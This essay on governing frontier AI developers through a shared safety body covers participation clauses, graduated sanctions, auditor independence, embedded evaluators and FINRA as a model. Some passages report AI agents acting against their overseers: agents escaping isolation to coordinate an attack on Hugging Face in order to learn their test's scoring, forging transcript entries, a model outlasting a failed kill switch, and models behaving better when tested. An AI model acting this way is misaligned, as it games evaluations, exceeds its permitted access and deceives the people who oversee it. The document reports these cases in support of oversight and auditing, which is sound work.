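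The model also assumes that outsiders enjoy everything that members do. If each member instead received an extra benefit worth 2 that outsiders could not have, such as access to public contracts, the third developer would get 7 by joining and 6 by staying out. The fourth and fifth would also gain by joining, so all five would sign. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, worked similarly. It restricted trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders.

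### Waiting until enough companies have signed

A developer may be willing to join but not want to go first. A minimum participation clause deals with this by delaying members' duties until enough companies have signed. A company can then sign without worrying that it will be the only one to slow down.

If the clause required all five developers in the example to sign, each would get 11 by signing and nothing by refusing. But if one refused, the other four could write a new agreement without it, and the developer that refused would get 12. A developer that expected this would refuse. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires. This suggests to him that the clauses usually help countries coordinate and do little to stop free riding.

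Only counting companies would not work well in AI, because five small developers could bring the agreement into force while the leading ones stayed out. The clause could instead name the companies that must sign, or require signatures from the developers of, say, eight of the ten most capable models. A high threshold gives each leading company a veto over the start of the agreement, but a low one leaves members exposed to strong rivals outside it.

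Developers could set a different threshold of signatories for each duty instead of choosing one for all of them. Reporting incidents to one another takes little effort and is useful even if only two companies do it, so that duty could begin at once. The duty to delay a release could wait until most of the leading developers had signed.

The agreement also needs a rule for a rival that appears later. If members' duties ended whenever an outsider caught up, one outsider could destroy the agreement. Members could instead let the independent directors suspend only the duty to delay, while testing and inspections continued.

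### Companies that may stay outside

Meta joined other developers in signing the White House accord, perhaps because the accord had the president's support and no agreed penalties. But Mark Zuckerberg opposed the plan for a federally supervised body, which would have demanded more. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and runs its own data centres, so business customers and cloud suppliers have little power to make it join such a body. A government could have more influence.

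Meta may also doubt that its rivals would treat it fairly. According to 李, the planned authority had not settled its membership rules by late September. Some people in the industry feared that it would create a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say over the standards. A company that expects its competitors to write rules that disadvantage it has a good reason to stay out, even if it would welcome common rules. The founders could make membership more attractive by giving later members equal votes and inviting them to help write the first standards.

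Joining would be harder for open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download and run. They cannot withdraw a dangerous model after release, so a rule requiring withdrawal would in effect forbid open-weight release. Suspending a certificate as a sanction would also have little effect on a model that thousands of people have already copied. But anyone can test a published model, so some breaches would be easier to detect.

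Some companies that favour open models are willing to make common promises, as Mistral and Hugging Face did when they signed the Paris call. Hugging Face could be particularly useful because many developers rely on its website to distribute their models. If it listed only models that had passed the body's tests, a developer would have to comply or find another way to reach users.

None of the ten companies that A Haber names as signatories of the Paris call is Chinese, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Chinese developers might get little from a body led by American companies. Its certificate would not help a company much if the US government still kept that company out of the American market, and either government might object to foreign inspectors in a Chinese laboratory. A separate Chinese body could use the same tests, and each body could accept the other's results,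 but that would require an agreement between the two governments.

American members would still have a reason to follow the rules in the meantime. A Chinese rival gives a member more to gain from breaking them only to the extent that the two compete for the same customers. Many American banks and government agencies probably wouldn't switch to a Chinese model if an American one arrived two months late.

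### From a private warning to expulsion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should usually start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company does not cooperate. They picture the measures as a pyramid, because most cases should end at the bottom and very few should reach the top, where a company loses its licence. The severe measures still matter in the mild cases, since a company is more likely to listen to a regulator that could close it down.

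The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found something similar in communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she lists graduated sanctions among the features that lasting arrangements shared. A first offence often brought only a small penalty, and penalties grew with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. Even a small penalty reminds an offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheating is noticed.

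A shared safety body for AI could use a ladder such as this one:

1. a private warning, with a deadline for correcting the problem
2. more frequent inspections at the member's expense
3. publication of the breach
4. a fine that rises with each repetition
5. suspension of the model's certificate, so that customers who require one have to stop using the model
6. suspension of the member's votes and other benefits while its duties continue
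7. expulsion

Starting gently makes sense when a breach is an honest mistake. Potoski and Prakash think that some facilities broke environmental rules because they did not know what the rules required, and a warning may be enough for those. They also found better compliance in states whose regulators were less inclined to fine facilities, though those regulators may have been lenient because the facilities already behaved well. A gentle start also encourages AI developers to report their own failures, because a company that expects a large fine for an agent's escape will be tempted to hide it.

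But a warning will not deter a member from a planned breach worth $2 billion. If the body is unwilling to expel anyone, *V* drops out of the formula, and the fine alone has to deter the breach. Even with a 90% chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $2.2 billion. The body must therefore be free to skip the lower steps when a breach is deliberate or dangerous. It should do so when a developer publishes an untested model's weights, because a warning cannot undo the release.

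Private warnings can also conceal favouritism. The body could publish the number of warnings each year and name any company that missed its deadline.

### Expulsion and exit

Expelling a member may give it what it wants. If the other four developers in Barrett's example expelled the fifth for refusing to wait, they would still wait themselves, so the expelled company would get 12, one more than it got as a member when it complied. Expulsion punishes a company only if the company loses benefits worth more to it than freedom from the rules.

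The body would also lose its inspectors' access to the laboratory that most needed inspecting, along with the company's incident reports and contributions. The remaining members would have to compete with a company that no longer tested its models, and some might leave too. Directors who foresee this will hesitate to expel a major developer, and the developer knows it, so it has less reason to fear expulsion.

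Suspending a company's benefits while its duties continue avoids much of this problem. The company could no longer vote, use the body's certificate or qualify for cheaper insurance, but its contract would still require it to admit inspectors and test its models. If it refused, the body could keep the company's deposit and ask an arbitrator to order it to comply. Expulsion makes sense mainly for a company that has already shut the inspectors out and ignored the arbitrator. The body then has little access left to lose, and it can at least warn customers and governments that it no longer vouches for the company's models.

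A member can also free itself by resigning. It is most likely to resign just before an especially profitable release, when *g* is highest, so the contract needs the one-year notice period described earlier.

If leaving is too hard, though, fewer developers will join. Nobody knows how strict the rules will be in three years, and a company may reasonably refuse to commit to whatever a future board decides. The agreement could let a member leave within 60 days of any major new duty, keep its deposit and avoid that duty, as long as it followed the older rules until its notice period ended. An independent appeal would also protect members, and would matter more if governments required membership to do business.

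Whether members stay also depends on what they believe about one another. Barrett argues that a threat strong enough to keep members from leaving would also keep them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But his model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A developer that cheats in secret keeps the benefits of membership while its rivals lose time by waiting. Even an honest member may leave or start cheating if it suspects that others are cheating. Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits can reverse this process, because companies contribute more willingly when they trust that others are doing the same.

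## How compliance would be checked

An outside audit can catch breaches and reassure members that their rivals are complying, but it can fail at any of six steps. Someone has to turn the obligation into a claim that evidence could disprove, choose and pay an auditor, and give the auditor access. The auditor then gathers evidence and reports a finding, and someone has to act on that finding.

Testing a model is different from auditing the company that built it. A tester gives the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and records what it does. These tests don't show whether the developer has left the model's weights on a badly protected server. An auditor examines the company's processes to find out who can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the alerts from the monitoring software, and who can overrule the safety team.

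A certificate reduces the results of a compliance check to a yes or no, so a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how thorough the check was.

### Turning a promise into a claim

The White House accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not access systems in unintended ways. An auditor cannot check every future action of every model, but could test a narrower claim, such as a developer's claim that its software detects at least 95% of its agents' attempts to reach a forbidden system. The auditor could stage 200 such attempts without warning the staff. If the software missed 30, the detection rate would be 85% and the claim would be false.

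Evaluators have already done similar work. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

This step fails if the company picks only claims it expects to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors set their own measures and check a company against the law, industry practice and its own statements. It also recommends that audits cover models a company uses only internally.

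### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for their next contract. The best evidence on how this affects their honesty comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured their pollution in three seasons and sent a report to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban one that filed false reports. But plants chose their own auditors and often paid them too little to cover the measurements. Plants outside the new scheme paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile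 factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
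3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat visits, or back-checks, could deter auditors from inventing readings without covering every plant. If the colleges picked each plant independently with a 20% chance, an auditor who invented the readings at five plants had a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them rechecked.

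The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges secretly repeated some readings at these plants too. They found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than much lower ones.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Plants audited under it also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

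Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were better under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting honest firms. This suggests that approving only reputable auditors may not be enough for a shared safety body if its members can still choose and pay them.

The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. They think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe.

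### How much of this would work in AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment would be harder because AI has few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while METR alone is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Auditors also specialise, so a body that needed an expert on biological weapons might have only one or two to choose from. Illinois's mandatory audits and California's register of auditors could bring more firms into the market, though some may have little experience.

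Back-checks would need more preparation than they did in Gujarat. Laboratories can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but honest testers can get different results from the same AI model if they give it different instructions, tools or amounts of time. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests only if the first had kept the exact version of the model and a full record of the settings. Until testers can reliably reproduce one another's results, it would be unfair to base their pay on how closely those results agree.

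AI auditors can depend on a company for more than fees. METR does not take payment for its independent assessments, but it accepts free use of the models. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

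Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the private non-profit body that has overseen American accounting firms since 2002. This body would need a government to approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What embedded evaluators can see

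Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them.

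METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at this level by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

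Even the highest level is limited in practice by how much a small team can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners.

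OpenAI started its programme on 16 November with four assessors, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

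These are useful questions, but the assessors have much narrower access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the pledge.

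Outsiders need a simple way to tell such arrangements apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, in which the auditor sees more secret information and examines the company more broadly, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

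Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do these audits and would benefit from more demand for them. This makes their admission about the top two levels more persuasive. For now, even a very good auditor has to accept some of a frontier developer's claims without verifying them.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

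After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI, the company responsible, invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate at its offices. Independent researchers do not usually get this kind of access after a serious incident. The three researchers published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, according to Fortune (2026).

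The researchers learned far more than outsiders could have learned from the public record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

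OpenAI decided which questions the researchers could investigate. The researchers did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

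According to The Decoder, METR has since described the access investigators would need to examine such an incident thoroughly. The table compares this with the access the researchers had at OpenAI.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the researchers had in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two main models; OpenAI had locked away the one behind about 95% of the agents |
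| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The researchers' understanding also depended on OpenAI's continued goodwill. The company had planned a two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for it. It then invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much fuller set, which led them to expand and revise the report considerably. Had the work ended after the first visit, the public would have received a thinner and less reliable account, even though the researchers were honest.

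The evidence was difficult to trust. Agents had inserted false entries into about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small and obvious ones, but could not rule out better forgeries. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The researchers caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

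METR needs good relations with developers, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. METR had taken no fee, so paying auditors from a central fund would not have solved this problem. A contractual right of entry would help more, because auditors could return without an invitation and would have less reason to soften their reports.

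### Keeping the developer's secrets

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could trick or bribe. Auditors rarely need their own copy of the weights, since they can test the model on the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

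An auditor also has to protect its notes, which may describe weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes automatic checks on new logins, security tests at least once a year, and escalation of any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. A shared safety body could require such measures for accreditation, so developers would not have to negotiate them with every auditor.

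According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Such control could also let a company hide embarrassing facts. The same technical detail may be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk, so the body could appoint an independent referee to read disputed passages and decide whether the company may remove them. Without a referee, an evaluator such as METR can tell the public that it objects to a redaction, but readers cannot judge who is right.

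Testing can be dangerous, since testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July came from cybersecurity evaluations. The company paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and imposed new requirements on the testing organisations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Such requirements are sensible, but a company could use them to exclude testers who criticise it, which is another reason for the shared body to write them.

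### Making someone act on the findings

Under Gujarat's old system for auditing factory pollution, the regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator wasn't following them up, but they lost. Once the reports became more accurate, plants had reason to fear them, since the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most.

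AI audits have mostly led to better documents so far. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew partly on evidence from an earlier review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For the earlier review, METR had read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the February report, and promised another review if the final text changed in ways that affected its opinion. Such a review is a useful check on what a company tells the public, but it does not oblige the company to change how it works.

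A shared safety body could set a deadline for fixing each serious finding, as the Bangladesh Accord did for its inspectors' findings, and the auditor could return to check the fix. If the company missed the deadline, the auditor would report it to the body, which could stop the release. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a chance to correct factual errors before the report is published, which is fair as long as companies cannot use it to delay publication.

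### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Auditors see only a small part of what happens inside a company, so they also depend on reports from the company and its staff. An Axios report cited by Fladgate said that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had exceeded bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Most of these may be trivial. But on 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Other developers could have learned from that failure immediately.

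The public often hears about incidents late. Australians did not learn of the June intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal until 23 September, when the prime minister disclosed it. A 2025 California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a loss of control over a model qualifies as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a website and hurt nobody might therefore not qualify.

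The shared body would need a wider definition of an incident that included near misses. It would also have to avoid punishing members for honest reporting, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks. In American aviation, pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The body could similarly waive its fines for accidents that a member reported within a few days, and impose them when an auditor found an incident that the member had hidden.

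Staff may know about problems that their company would rather not report, but OpenAI's programme makes it harder for them to tell the assessors. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but someone who fears for their job is unlikely to come forward if OpenAI will know. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

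Encouragement from an employer is not enough to protect a whistleblower. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The body's contract could require this and make members release employees from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from speaking to an auditor about safety. Much of an employee's wealth may be in company shares, so the contract should forbid members from cancelling or withholding shares in retaliation.

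### Whether today's tests can support a certificate

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but there is a strong case that they cannot show that it is safe. When a test finds nothing dangerous, another tester with better prompts might still have found something. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more safely than usual.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so a model that carries out a million tasks a day might fail at 3,000 of them. A tester would need about three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure a day. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading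 within days, because the developer may change the model or the software around it.

Supporters of certification can reply that an AI auditor could certify specific findings, such as that a named version of a model had passed specified tests or that the company's monitoring had detected 95% of staged attacks, without promising safety. Accountants similarly approve a company's accounts without promising that the company will survive. Today's tests are also good enough to justify refusing a certificate, since a single dangerous result can be conclusive.

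Narrow certificates of this kind would need common criteria. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched on 17 June, plans to publish some (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. One layer of its specifications will set out requirements and guidance, and another will help assessors check compliance. A company that builds a product on someone else's model could reuse the evidence from the model's own assessment. This would save a lot of work, but a mistake in the first assessment could spread to every product that relied on it.

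OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's work as part of a missing "trust layer" in which third parties check whether standards are met. Appia's announcement does not mention any power to inspect or punish a developer, so a shared safety body would have to supply those powers itself. Appia's specifications also have to suit everything from factory equipment to loan decisions, and it isn't clear how thoroughly they will cover the most serious risks from frontier models.

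The main danger of a narrow certificate is that customers and politicians will read it as a promise of safety. The body could reduce this danger by stating on each certificate which version of the model the auditor examined, what access they had and which risks nobody tested. The certificate should also lapse when the developer makes a major change to the model or its safeguards.

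## Self-regulation under a public regulator

FINRA, a private non-profit corporation that took its present form in 2007, writes rules for about 3,200 American brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It inspects and disciplines them, and is funded mainly by their fees. A firm that loses its FINRA membership generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas an AI developer can sell its models without a private body's certificate. FINRA's power comes largely from a statute, and a similar body without one would be much weaker.

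### What the law gives FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, requires a brokerage firm to belong to a registered securities association unless it trades only on a stock exchange where it is a member. FINRA is the only such association open to ordinary brokerage firms, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot move to a more lenient association.

The Act also puts FINRA under the SEC. FINRA has to file its new rules with the SEC, which can approve a rule only if it is consistent with the Act. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. If FINRA neglects to enforce its rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities or cancel its registration. A member that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

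FINRA has power over individuals too. Brokers must register with it and pass its exams, and it can bar them from the industry. A manager may fear a ban much more than a fine that the firm pays. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggests a similar licence for the safety officers who approve a developer's evaluations.

| Support | FINRA | An AI body without government backing |
|---|---|---|
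| Membership | The law requires it of nearly every firm that deals with the public | Voluntary, so a developer can stay out and still sell its models |
| Rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | Members agree to them by contract, and no public authority can strengthen weak ones |
| Duty to enforce | The SEC can punish FINRA for neglect | The board can overlook a breach unless another member or an outside party can sue |
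| Individuals | A barred broker has to leave the industry | A developer could still employ someone who had lost a licence |
| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | Arbitration or an ordinary lawsuit |

Arbitration could replace the appeals fairly well, but there is no private substitute for compulsory membership or for a supervisor that can punish the industry body for doing nothing. Thomas argues that without outside pressure, an industry body serves its members best by writing one set of rules that meets the legal minimum and then stopping. He would let the supervising agency demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate.

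The history of American stock exchanges supports him. In the 1930s the SEC left most regulation to the industry, and its chairman, William O. Douglas, said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, private regulation then proved too weak for the market, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. An AI body that begins with light supervision will probably come under stricter supervision too, and Congress may act in less than forty years if an AI model causes a disaster.

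### How FINRA makes a rule

Some brokerage firms hire many brokers with bad records, and a few close without paying the customers who win claims against them. In May 2019, FINRA asked for comments on a proposal for dealing with such firms. Once a year, it would count the disciplinary actions, customer complaints and similar events at each firm and compare the results with limits for firms of that size. FINRA could label a firm with an exceptionally bad record "restricted" and make it deposit money that it could not withdraw without permission. Before that, the firm would have one chance to get below the limits by dismissing brokers, and it could ask for a hearing.

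FINRA filed a revised version with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC published it on 4 December, took comments, opened formal proceedings to consider the objections and received an amendment from FINRA. The SEC approved the rule on 30 July 2021, 238 days after publication. The Act allows at most 240. The rule took effect in January 2022, two years and eight months after FINRA first proposed it.

A rule about dangerous AI models could be out of date before it had gone through this process. But the Act lets fees and routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An AI law could let testers replace a leaked test the same way. This faster route might not work for more important changes, because Thomas believes the Constitution requires government approval before any new rule takes effect.

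Approval also means little if the supervisor has no time to read what it approves. *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose* (Tierney, 2023) examined about 33,000 SEC notices and found that the agency had published the vast majority on behalf of self-regulatory organisations. Many of these were minor, but someone still has to identify the few that were not.

### How FINRA disciplines a firm

A case usually starts with an inspection, a customer's complaint or suspicious trading data. FINRA's staff can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can be barred for that alone. Most cases settle. If the firm contests the charges, a panel of three hears the case. A FINRA employee chairs it, and the other two members come mainly from the industry, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council before going to the SEC.

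This arrangement would be awkward in AI because almost anyone senior at another frontier developer would be judging a direct rival. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can find panelists who know the business but do not compete closely with the accused. An AI body would need to draw its panelists from retired staff, academics or engineers in other industries.

The case against Alpine Securities, a small firm in Salt Lake City, shows how long a contested case can take. Alpine charged customers a monthly fee of $5,000 per account. According to FINRA, most of them did not know about the fee, or that Alpine was taking their cash and securities to cover it. In 2022 a panel ordered Alpine's expulsion, told it to repay more than $2.3 million and issued a cease-and-desist order.

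Alpine appealed, which suspended the expulsion. In April 2023, FINRA began a second, faster proceeding to expel the firm because it had concluded that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine sued to stop the second proceeding.

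In the original case, the National Adjudicatory Council upheld Alpine's expulsion in March 2025 but reduced the repayment to about $802,000, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025). The council's decision, FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025), confirms that Alpine had misused customers' assets. The council then put its order on hold until the SEC could review it. Alpine filed its arguments with the SEC in July 2025, more than three years after the panel had ordered its expulsion.

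Some of this delay protects firms that FINRA has wrongly accused, and the council did change part of the panel's decision. But a sanction would be nearly useless if an AI developer could keep selling a dangerous model for three years while it appealed.

### FINRA's record

FINRA imposed about $59 million in fines in 2024, down from just under $90 million in 2023. The 2024 total averaged less than $20,000 per member firm. Most firms pay nothing in a given year, and individual cases are often small. In one case that became final in February 2026, FINRA fined a firm and its owner $100,000 and suspended the owner for a year because he had recklessly left out important facts when selling securities, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions April 2026* (2026).

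Large firms can pay much larger fines with little harm. In 2021, FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood, whose failures had harmed millions of customers. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue in the previous year. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply.

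In principle, the threat of expulsion should make up for low fines, since an expelled brokerage loses its whole business. That threat is credible against a firm like Alpine, but FINRA seems much less likely to expel a brokerage owned by one of the largest banks, because millions of customers would have to move their accounts. An AI body would face this problem with nearly every member.

FINRA's record on individual brokers is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied the disciplinary and employment records of about 1.2 million financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did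 found work at another firm within a year.

Customers could have found this information on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free public website for looking up brokers' records, but evidently many do not look or do not act on what they find. A shared safety body for AI that relied mainly on publishing breaches could have the same problem. But a bank that spends millions on AI is more likely to read about a developer's failures than a pensioner is to look up a broker.

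The rule on restricted firms was meant to help with repeat offenders. But FINRA labeled no firms as restricted in the first year it could do so, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities disputes. SLCG thought at least 13 firms qualified, though it had only public information. A firm could also have avoided the label by dismissing its worst brokers, which would have meant the rule was working. Still, FINRA's inaction is somewhat surprising, since it had waited more than two and a half years for the power.

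FINRA has some good answers to its critics. It collected the records that allowed researchers to measure repeat misconduct, and nobody knows how much more misconduct there would have been without FINRA. In 2022 it removed the recommended upper limits on fines for many serious violations by medium-sized and large firms. It also argues that Congress has relied on private organisations since the country's early history, and that a ruling against it could cripple dozens of others, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023).

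It is also unclear whether the government would supervise brokers better. A witness criticising the present system told the House Financial Services Committee (2024) that the SEC oversees self-regulatory organisations inadequately, and that these organisations together have about as many staff and as much money as the SEC. But if the SEC took over their work without a much larger budget, supervision of brokers could easily get worse.

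### How much power Congress can give a private body

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let private organisations help run a public programme only if a government agency can approve, reject or change what those organisations do. Otherwise a company could be regulated by people, perhaps its competitors, whom voters cannot remove.

Alpine used the doctrine to challenge FINRA's expedited expulsion proceeding. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that expulsion would have put Alpine out of the industry, because virtually every firm that trades securities has to join FINRA. A later victory at the SEC could not have restored Alpine's business.

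In this preliminary ruling, the court let FINRA continue its case as long as it did not expel Alpine without SEC review. The court did not decide whether FINRA as a whole was constitutional. FINRA changed its rules so that an expulsion in an expedited proceeding has to wait for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and in 2026 a court dismissed Alpine's constitutional suit.

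In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that writes and enforces national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An appeals court in New Orleans struck down the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could not change the Authority's rules when it disagreed with them. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court upheld the Authority's rule-making power but struck down its enforcement power, because the Authority could investigate and punish people and the FTC became involved only afterwards. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law.

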